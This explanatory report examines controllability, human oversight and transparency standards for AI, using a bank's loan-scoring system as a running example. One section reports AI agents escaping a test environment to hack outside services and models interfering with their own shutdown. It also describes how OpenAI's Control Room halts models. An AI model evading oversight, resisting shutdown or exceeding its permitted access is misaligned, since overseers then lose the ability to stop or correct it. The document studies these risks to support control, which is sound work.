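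The ISO 26262 rating works less well when nobody is driving. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) notes that the current way of classifying risk does not account for the influence of driving automation. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a change for highly automated cars, while keeping the existing human-centred rating at the lower levels of automation. The new rating would be

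C = min(3, T + Δ)

T is a class from 0 to 3 for transferability, and Δ is a penalty for poor predictability. A car in transferability class 1 with a penalty of 1 would receive a rating of 2, and the worst possible rating is 3. The rating never improves when either component gets worse. If the car industry adopted something like this, its notion of controllability would move closer to the one in TS 8200, where handovers are also central.

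### Testing the controls

The 2021 proposal for TS 8200 stated that the effectiveness of a handover "needs to be tested", while the published introduction states that the effectiveness of control "can be tested". The difference may be partly due to drafting rules, since ISO and IEC don't allow requirements in an introduction, and the specification has a full clause on testing.

That clause separates verification from validation. In software engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. ISO/IEC divide verification tests into functional tests, which normally check what a system does, and non-functional tests, which check how well it does it. The free preview does not include the procedures, but tests for the loan system might look like this.

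| Kind of test | What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Gives the pause instruction during normal lending | The state changes to "paused" and no payment leaves |
| Functional | Sends the same instruction from an unauthorised account | The state does not change |
| Functional | Hands control from the night program to an officer | Only the officer's instructions now take effect |
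| Non-functional | Gives the pause instruction at the busiest hour of the month | The system pauses within the agreed time |
| Non-functional | Cuts the connection to the control panel | The system pauses by itself |

To validate the controls, the bank could create a realistic surge on an ordinary working day, without warning the staff, and count the bad loans. A pause function that passes all five tests in the table could still fail this one, because staff take six minutes to notice that they need it. The clause also has a heading for "retrospective validation", which presumably means checking the controls against experience in use, for example by using event logs to see how earlier pauses went. Two annexes give examples of the documents that verification and validation should produce.

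Another heading, "Controllability levels of AI systems", suggests that the specification also has a scale for grading how controllable a system is. The free preview sets no maximum time for a halt and no acceptable failure rate, so a buyer who has read only the preview would have to choose both.

### How many halts are enough

Suppose the software firm halts a test copy of the loan system 300 times and every halt works. These results fall far short of showing that the halt function never fails.

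If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still at higher failure rates. The firm can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out rates much lower than that. For example, a system that fails once in every 200 halts would still pass the whole test about 22% of the time.

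The "rule of three" approximates the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, as 3/n after n trials without a failure. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 halts without a failure, and a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one of the 300 halts had failed, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

Testing a large number of halts is practical when a machine can run the tests. At one halt a minute, 3,000 would take 50 hours. Handovers between people take much longer to test, so a supplier will usually have far weaker evidence about them.

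The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the firm ran all 300 on a quiet Sunday, the results would be a poor guide to the last day of the month, when the server is overloaded and a halt is most likely to fail. A useful test report would give the number of halts, the conditions and the definition of failure, which should include a halt that works but takes too long. An outsider would likewise need to know how many halts OpenAI had timed, and how busy its systems were, to judge how reliable its 35-second limit is.

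### Agents that act outside their instructions

The loan model can't prevent a pause, because it only calculates scores and the pause acts on the ordinary software around it. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Many of its instructions arrive as text, which the model interprets. Whether the agent "can accept and execute" an instruction, as TS 8200 requires, therefore depends partly on how the model responds to the text.

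There is public evidence that agents sometimes exceed the limits their developers set. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI suspended parts of its training for two weeks and announced new rules for keeping control of models during training. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website, also mentions security incidents involving Anthropic and Meta systems and reports that US lawmakers are pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

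These incidents don't show that an agent ignored an instruction to stop. In Meta's case, the failure was partly human error, because a testing company's configuration error had given the model access to the internet. More direct evidence comes from Palisade Research, an American non-profit, which reported in 2025 that some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, even when instructed to allow it. These artificial tests don't establish how often this would happen in normal use, but they show that developers can't assume a model will obey.

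ISO/IEC list "system defection" among the causes of an out-of-control state. The term may simply mean a defect, but it could also describe a system that stops following its controller.

The usual reply is that control should sit outside the model, where it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. This fits the two-system design in TS 8200. OpenAI's Control Room is an example, and 凤凰网 explains how it works:

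1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If they find a problem that calls for a halt, they send the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more.

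The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, which the software consults to save time. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. A broken connection therefore stops the work, whereas it could leave another system out of control. The model can't get around the refusal by arguing, because it needs permission to generate text.

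Outside control works only if every request has to pass through it. In November 2026, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to others. The company had separate arrangements for shutting down models in its public services. Neither Control Room nor these arrangements would stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computer.

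The control also has to be out of reach of whoever it restrains. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming agent, a centrally managed policy is the only mechanism in the product that human users can't override, and only on devices they don't administer. An agent with administrator rights over the machine that enforces its limits could likewise override them.

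Even a perfect halt can't undo what the agent has already done. According to the handbook, no local control can reverse an external action, such as publishing a file or sending a message. Developers therefore require the agent to get permission before each such action. The bank could do the same by holding every payment until it passes a separate check. It would lose some of the speed that made automated lending attractive, but it would have far fewer loans to recover after a fault.

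Outside control is also much better at stopping an agent than at steering it. A controller can end a task by refusing the agent's requests, but getting the task finished another way requires the agent to understand and follow a new instruction. A supplier of agents should therefore test halts and changes of instruction separately. Three hundred successful halts through an outside system would be fairly good evidence that the next halt will work, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent decides. It would be weaker evidence if an agent had followed a changed instruction the same number of times, since it might behave differently when it recognises a test.

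## Human oversight as a set of requirements

ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", because a person can't oversee a system that accepts no instructions. But a controllable system may have no human oversight, since its controller can be another program. A bank could also have a pause function that works every time but no staff who know when to use it.

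Human oversight is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can understand its output and intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher bar in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers oversight meaningful if it improves the system's decisions instead of being a formality, and effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Testing oversight against these criteria requires the people who oversee the system, such as loan officers, to work through realistic decisions, whereas an engineer can test a pause function without them.

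### What Article 14 asks of people

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do. For the loan system, the list might translate as follows.

| Ability | Example at the bank |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | An officer knows that the model ignores factory closures, and can see the approval rate change |
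| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | An officer knows that a printed "decline" makes an application look worse than it is |
| Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or only a rank |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | An officer approves an applicant whom the system declined |
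| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | An officer pauses lending without leaving payments half finished |

A tester can check the last two abilities largely by trying out the software, but the first three depend on what a person knows and notices. The duty on automation bias is weaker than it may look because it concerns being aware of the bias, not resisting it. An officer who can define the bias but still accepts every recommendation arguably meets it. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, which goes further than the Act's wording.

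The Act divides oversight between the software firm, as provider, and the bank, as deployer. As VDE explains, the provider either builds an oversight measure into the system or specifies one for the deployer to carry out. The deployer has to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Here, the bank supplies the officer who can use the firm's override button. The firm may have met its own oversight obligations even if the bank gives each officer 400 decisions to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

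Article 14 contains no test for any of these abilities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes standards then under development as the future guide for such testing. Spain's AI supervision agency published a guideline, AESIA (2025), with practical recommendations to use until the harmonised standards are ready.

### Risk scenarios and reaction time

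In Europe, the draft standard prEN 18229-3 is intended to fill the gap. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British consultation page for the draft, describes it as a mix of requirements and guidance for any sector, primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, lists all the clause headings. The requirements themselves are in the draft, which DIN sells, so the applications to the loan system below illustrate the headings rather than the requirements.

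The draft ties oversight to risk management, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. The reaction timeframe is presumably the time a person has to act before harm occurs, and it varies widely even within the loan system.

| Risk scenario | Time to act | Measure that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudsters submit hundreds of invented applications | Minutes | Continuous monitoring |
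| A fault pushes approvals to 95% | Until the day's payments leave | Intervention after an alert |
| The system wrongly declines a good applicant | A day or two, before the applicant goes elsewhere | Intervention after an alert |
| The system steadily rejects good applicants from one district | Months, with harm building up throughout | Retrospective review |

The timeframe has to cover detection, handover and the halt, so staff who need eight minutes for detection and handover alone can't meet a five-minute timeframe.

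### Review, alerts and monitoring

The draft's three categories of measure are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None requires a person to approve every decision, which many people take "human in the loop" to mean. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The loan system makes 20 decisions a minute, so if a proper check takes ten minutes, approving each decision would keep 200 officers permanently busy, and the bank would have gained little by automating.

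Retrospective review takes far fewer people because reviewers can work from a sample. Suppose 2% of the system's refusals are wrong and an officer reviews 150 refusals. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. But if the officer recognises only half of the wrong refusals, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. A single mistake also can't show whether most mistakes come from one district. To discover that, the bank would need a larger sample and somebody who compares districts.

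With alert-triggered intervention, the system alerts an officer when a set condition is met, such as an approval rate above 80% for five minutes or an application unlike any in its training data. If 2% of applications trigger an alert, officers receive 24 an hour, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them takes four officers. If a recession doubles the number of alerts, those four fall behind by 24 cases every hour. The draft's clause on "overload and conflict" could deal with this, for example by making the system slow down when the queue gets too long. Alerts also depend on the system detecting its own difficulties. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions about oversight includes the belief that systems will hand over atypical cases to people.

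Continuous monitoring suits dangers that develop too fast for review and that nobody has written an alert for. It is also tedious, and it has a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 and the EDPS quotes. The owner installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Monitoring works for the behaviour of the whole system but hardly at all for single decisions, because an officer can notice a jump in the approval rate but can't recalculate 20 credit scores a minute.

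### Disregard, override, reverse, or move to a safe state

The draft has a separate clause for each of the four functions by which a designated person can intervene. They differ mainly in when the person acts and on how much:

- *Disregard*: the officer leaves the system's output aside and decides from the application itself.
- *Override*: the officer replaces the output with another decision before it takes effect.
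- *Reverse*: the officer undoes a decision that has already taken effect.
- *Safe state transition*: the officer moves the whole system to a safe state, such as a pause in lending.

In the bank's current setup, the system issues decisions within seconds, so an officer has no chance to disregard or override them. The officer can only reverse them afterwards. This works much better for refusals, which the bank can reopen, than for approvals, because the bank can't recall money that a borrower has already spent. Holding payments until the evening would give officers several hours to correct approvals. A requirement to provide override could therefore force a change in the bank's business process as well as in the firm's software.

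This bears on the clause about "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Such intervention is sometimes infeasible. A protective switch on a power grid has to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to intervene, though the provider can still let people set the limits in advance and review each disconnection afterwards. The loan system also decides too fast for anyone to intervene, but only the bank's promise of quick money prevents intervention between the decision and the payment. If the clause let providers count that as technical infeasibility, they could avoid real-time oversight by making their systems fast. Under a strict version, the first questions would be whether a delay would make intervention possible and what harm the delay would do.

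The firm can also leave some measures to the bank. The draft has clauses on the conditions for this, on notifications, and on "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after other measures. The last clause suggests that a provider can't leave unlimited risk for the deployer's staff to manage. Without such a limit, the firm could sell a model with a serious known fault and write in the manual that a trained officer must check every result.

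### Two reviewers for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. VDE notes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule is disproportionate under Union or national law. Police and border forces are obvious users of the technology, so the exception could matter a great deal.

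The draft covers these systems in about three pages, with headings on the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, the review process and interface, the reviewers' independence and competence, and documentation. Technical prevention would build the check into the system, so that an officer on the street never receives an unreviewed match.

The value of a double check depends mostly on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure is still 20%. Reviewers who work separately can also make the same mistake because two people look alike, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%.

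The loan system doesn't identify people, so these rules don't apply to it. But the bank could use the same method for loans above a certain size, by blocking payment until two officers have approved the loan without seeing each other's decisions. It would be a much weaker check if the second officer signed a form that already showed the first officer's approval.

### Guidance from ISO and IEC

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was still a draft when national bodies began voting on it in November 2025. According to its scope, it covers human control and monitoring of AI systems, extends TS 8200, and applies to all types of organisation throughout the life cycle. It therefore applies to the bank as directly as to the firm, whereas the European draft is written primarily for the firm.

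The documents also differ in how much they require. To take two invented examples, 42105, as guidance, might advise giving overseers enough time, and the bank could decide that 72 seconds is enough. A European requirement might limit the number of alerts per officer per hour. But guidance can cover matters that are hard to judge as pass or fail, such as whether managers resent officers who overrule the system. A bank that wants firm commitments from a supplier would do better to write its own figures into the contract than to ask for adherence to 42105.

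### Whether reviewers catch errors

Every measure above relies on people recognising wrong outputs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

Some of the largest effects come from an experiment with radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong:

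| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers lost almost 37 percentage points. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a product that got 30% of cases wrong would probably soon lose its users' trust, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. They do show that expertise doesn't fully protect readers from wrong suggestions. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy and wrong advice reduced it below the level they achieved without AI.

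The effort needed to correct an AI system also affects oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A loan officer who can accept a decision with one click but has to fill in a form to override it is in a similar position.

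Other experiments have found that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their minds. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Algorithm aversion, here meaning the rejection of correct advice, was significantly more common in both groups.

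The most relevant experiment for the bank is by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each banker chose one would-be borrower from each of 12 pairs. The borrowers had earlier played a game in which they could repay as much of a loan as they liked, and the banker's pay depended on how much a chosen borrower had repaid. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

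The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one candidate two points above the other, they picked that candidate only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. They were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

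That last result casts doubt on a law that relies on awareness, because people who knew of a specific fault in the system still let it influence them. However, the warning was about discrimination, not automation bias, and only a few euros were at stake. The result also shows that low reliance does not make oversight effective, since the professionals rejected plenty of advice but not selectively enough to remove the bias.

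Trust may explain the contrast with the radiologists, who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. An officer who has worked for a year with a system that is nearly always right would probably be more like them than like the participants in a short online experiment.

People can also improve on an algorithm's advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, though it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore a poor algorithm. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, found no evidence that bankers with the final say over AI investment advice override it inefficiently.

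### Running a test for automation bias

The European draft has a clause on testing for automation bias. It takes up less than a page, so it probably leaves much of the method to the provider. The firm could run a test like this:

1. It collects 60 old applications for which experts agree on the right decision.
2. It changes the system's recommendation to the wrong one in 12 of them.
3. Twenty loan officers review all 60 on the normal screen, at the normal pace, without knowing which recommendations are wrong.
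4. Twenty similar officers review the same applications with no recommendation.
5. A third group of 20 decides first, then sees the recommendation and can change the decision.

Each group has 20 × 12 = 240 chances to get one of the altered applications right. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Group | Right decisions on the 12 altered applications | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 192 of 240 | 80% |
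| Recommendation shown from the start | 120 of 240 | 50% |
| Officer decides first | 144 of 240 | 60% |

The officers who saw the recommendation from the start missed half of the planted errors. Those who saw no recommendation got 20% of the same applications wrong, so automation bias accounts for 30 points of the 50% failure rate and the difficulty of the files for the other 20. With 240 decisions, the 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and more if the officers differ a lot from one another.

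*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a narrower measure, the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns. In the third group, officers began with 192 correct decisions and abandoned 48 of them, or 25%. This measure isolates the effect of the advice, but it requires people to decide before they see the advice, which, according to *Trusting the Tool*, reduces the over-reliance being measured. That may be one reason the West Point comparison, which also recorded a first judgement, found such low rates. If officers will see the recommendation at once in daily work, the firm should test them that way.

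A catch rate alone is also easy to game, because an officer who overrules everything catches every planted error. The test has to count correct recommendations that officers wrongly overrule as well. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that officers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. If all mistakes are equally bad, oversight reduces their number only when

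e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and officers correct half of these but wrongly overrule 10% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 decisions, they remove 10 of the 20 mistakes and add 98 new ones. To reduce the total number of mistakes, they would have to overrule fewer than about 1% of the correct outputs. If officers instead see only doubtful cases, and 20% of those outputs are wrong, they remove 100 mistakes per 1,000 cases and add 80. This is a strong argument for alerts that reliably identify doubtful cases. It is also consistent with a study of consumer lending by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, which found human judgement indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases.

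Officers will probably perform better in an office test than in real work. They know that somebody is watching, and they soon become suspicious when one recommendation in five is wrong, whereas in real work it might be one in fifty. The bank could get a better estimate by planting a few wrong recommendations in the daily queue and blocking any payment that results. It would also have to repeat this, since behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

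None of this establishes what score is good enough. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed a minimal rule that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. The firm would then have to improve the model, restrict its use or add automatic limits, and could no longer name the officer as the safeguard.

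### Oversight in name only

Critics of oversight rules worry about cases where nobody applies a rule like Walter's. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure of the technology, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with 72 seconds per decision can't prevent many bad loans, but the officer's name is on every one of them. Both the firm and the bank's management can say that a human made the final decision. The EDPS adds that organisations that expect a human check can end up testing less thoroughly and deploying defective systems. Oversight would then make the system less safe than if everybody had treated it as fully automatic.

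The EDPS describes a real example from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Britain, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

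Defenders of oversight can reply that these cases show bad implementation. According to a checklist from the EDPS (2026), the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation, and processes should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is high. An employer can change workload, training and the authority to overrule. Several of the European draft's headings address these, including those on overload, training material and the review of oversight assignments. Removing the person would also leave a wrongly declined applicant with nobody to correct the mistake.

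The reply is convincing only for an organisation willing to measure its own oversight. The Polish offices could have found much of the problem by asking advisers how often a manager had told them not to change a category. Records of the time spent on each case would also help shift blame from overloaded officers to the managers who set their workload. The number of overrides is harder to interpret. If the bank's officers overrule one decision in a thousand, the system may be excellent or the officers may be approving whatever appears on the screen. The bank can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether the officers catch them.

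## Transparency as information for particular readers

An officer who checks refusals will examine tenants' applications more carefully if somebody has told the bank that the model makes more mistakes with tenants. ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is about deciding what information to give to whom. It is 45 pages long and costs 181 Swiss francs. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), has the same text.

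The taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system, but it sets no minimum for disclosure. ISO/IEC describe the listed items as "useful to consider in at least some cases" and leave each organisation to work out which ones apply. A supplier that "follows 12792" may therefore have disclosed a great deal or almost nothing. ISO/IEC also intend the list as a basis for standards on particular technologies, industries or regions. For example, a banking committee could pick 20 items from it and require lenders to disclose them.

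### Four levels of information

The standard sorts the items into four levels. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What belongs there | Example for the loan system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs | The bank moved 15 loan officers to other work |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, inputs and outputs, risk management, performance | For personal loans up to €20,000, not for mortgages |
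| Model | Type of technology, features, how developers built it, computing costs, correctness | The model calculates a score from income, debts and loan size |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Loans from 2012 to 2016, of which 4% went to tenants |

Datasets have their own level partly because several systems may use the same dataset. If a set of loan records includes hardly any tenants, every model trained on it may have the same weakness, and the users of all those models can learn about it from one description of the dataset.

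The context level covers matters that a technical manual would usually leave out. One example is power usage effectiveness, which ISO/IEC define as a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A centre that uses 12 gigawatt-hours, of which 10 reach the computers, has a figure of 1.2. This may matter to a town whose grid supplies the centre, though it doesn't help a loan applicant.

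The levels also let one organisation reuse another's documents. Suppose the software firm adds a chatbot, built on an open-source language model, that helps people fill in the loan form. Following an example that ISO/IEC give for such cases, the firm would:

- write a new system-level description of the whole product
- refer to the language model developer's own model-level documentation
- write a model-level description of the scoring model that it built itself
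- leave out the developer's advice on uses that have nothing to do with loans.

This saves work, but it also passes on any gaps. If the developer never tested the language model in Polish, the bank can't learn from the developer's documentation how well the chatbot serves Polish speakers.

### One system, three disclosures

Few readers need every item of information about an AI system. In ISO/IEC's examples, a customer wants to know whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor wants to know whether it conforms to requirements. The standard has a clause on stakeholders' needs and objectives and an annex with examples of roles. In *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on, that annex covered language data instead.

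Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, go further and define transparency by its readers. They consider a system transparent to a role to the degree that its structure makes it possible to answer the legitimate questions that come from that role's rights, obligations and practical responsibilities. They applied the idea to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before integrating it. A rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. This suggests choosing from the taxonomy by first listing a reader's questions and then picking the items that answer them.

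Suppose the firm tests its loan model on 10,000 past loans. Of the 9,000 borrowers who repaid, the model would have declined 1,800, or 20%. Of the 360 tenants who repaid, it would have declined 126, or 35%. Short disclosures for three readers might look like this.

| | For the bank | For an applicant | For an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | Can we rely on this system for our customers? | What happened to my application, and what can I do? | Does the system treat groups equally, and can I check? |
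| Purpose | Use for personal loans up to €20,000. Do not use for mortgages. | A computer system decided on your application. | Version 4.2, with a list of all changes since testing. |
| Inputs | Income, debts and loan size. Check incomes against payslips. | The system used the income, debts and loan size you entered. | Exact definition of each input and the code that processes it. |
| Errors | Declines about 20% of people who would repay, and about 35% of such tenants. Have an officer review refused tenants. | The system sometimes refuses people who could repay, and more often if they are tenants. | 1,800 of 9,000 good borrowers declined, including 126 of 360 tenants. Test file available on site. |
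| Data | Loans from 2012 to 2016. Retest if incomes or rents have changed a lot. | The firm built the system from records of past loans. | Source, dates and exclusions. Contains only people who received a loan. |
| Next step | Report unexpected results to the firm. | Ask a loan officer for a review within 30 days. | Request the event log for any application. |

The auditor needs the counts as well as the percentages. With only 360 tenants, the 35% has a margin of error of about five points. The auditor also needs to know that everyone in the test had received a loan, because the results may not hold for the kind of people lenders used to turn away.

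In the applicant's version, the bank would most like to remove the sentence about tenants, because a tenant could use it to complain or ask for a review. ISO/IEC's definition calls only for "appropriate" information, so it does not settle whether the sentence should stay. Under Brännström and colleagues' approach, it would stay if tenants have a right to contest refusals or to equal treatment, because that right makes their question legitimate.

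An auditor may need information from both the firm and the bank to answer some questions, such as how many people who would have repaid end up without a loan. In the firm's test, the model declined 35 of every 100 tenants who would have repaid and about 19 of every 100 others who would have repaid. Suppose that tenants ask for reviews less often, so officers reverse 5 of the 35 refusals for tenants and 9 of the 19 for others. That leaves 30 tenants and about 10 others without a loan, a wider gap than the model produced. The auditor would need both the firm's test results and the bank's record of reversals to see this. Brännström and colleagues use the term "framing trap", from earlier work by Selbst and others, for the mistake of judging a whole decision process by one component.

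### What to withhold, and from whom

ISO/IEC accept that some items should stay private. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming a dataset's funder, and publishing what data labellers earned may invade their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item, including whether it would do people more harm than good. The published standard has a separate clause on these constraints, which the 2024 draft lacked.

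The weakness of this clause is that the organisation weighing whether to disclose information may be the one that disclosure would embarrass. The firm could decide that its error rate for tenants is commercially sensitive. A stricter standard could require it to state what it has withheld, why, and who may see it.

Disclosure can also help people cheat, though the danger differs a lot from item to item. Take two facts about the loan system:

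- *The approval limit.* The system declines applications if repayments would take 40% or more of the applicant's income.
- *The fraud rule.* The system holds applications for checking if more than five come from one device within an hour.

An honest applicant at 48% can use the first fact to ask for a smaller loan, which is what the bank wants. A dishonest one who earns €2,000 a month can claim to earn €2,500, which lowers the figure to 38.4%, but the bank can catch this by asking for payslips. The second fact hardly helps honest applicants, but a fraudster who knows about it will send five applications and change devices. The bank can publish the first fact fairly safely as long as it checks incomes, but not the second.

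Keeping the rule secret gives less protection than it seems to, because fraudsters can test it. Someone who sends four applications, then five, then six may find the limit in an afternoon. Publishing the rule would still help every later fraudster, who would no longer need to test it.

The firm could show the rule to an auditor and tell the public only that fraud checks exist. The auditor could then publish what the ISO/IEC standard calls an *attestation*, a statement that somebody has demonstrated that a system meets specified requirements, without revealing the rule. The firm could also publish what the standard calls a *digital fingerprint* of its secret rulebook, a sequence of bits calculated from the document that changes if anybody alters it. An inspector could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the auditor saw the same version, but applicants would still have to trust the auditor.

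### Three sets of duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the word "transparency" to duties that differ in who informs whom, and about what.

Article 13 concerns what the provider of a high-risk system tells the deployer, so that the deployer can interpret the output. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) sets out the rules for the instructions, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions cover:

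- who the provider is and how to contact it
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations
- any changes that the provider has planned in advance
- human oversight measures
- the hardware and maintenance that the system needs
- how its logging works.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that this duty does not apply if the fact is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and that there are exceptions for law enforcement. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text.

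According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* notes that the duty for publications applies only where no human has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. A newspaper whose editors check an AI-written article can therefore publish it without a label.

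The Commission has supported Article 50 with guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the guidelines cover scope and application, while the code covers technical measures.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the loan chatbot. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build it into their own systems, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

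| Duty | Who informs | Who receives it | What they receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions for use |
| Article 50, interaction | Provider | Person using the system | Notice that it is AI |
| Article 50, marking | Provider | Detection software, and people who use it | A machine-readable mark |
| Article 50, exposure | Deployer | People who see the content or are subject to the system | Notice of the deepfake, text or system |
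| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Technical documentation, integration information and a training summary, respectively |

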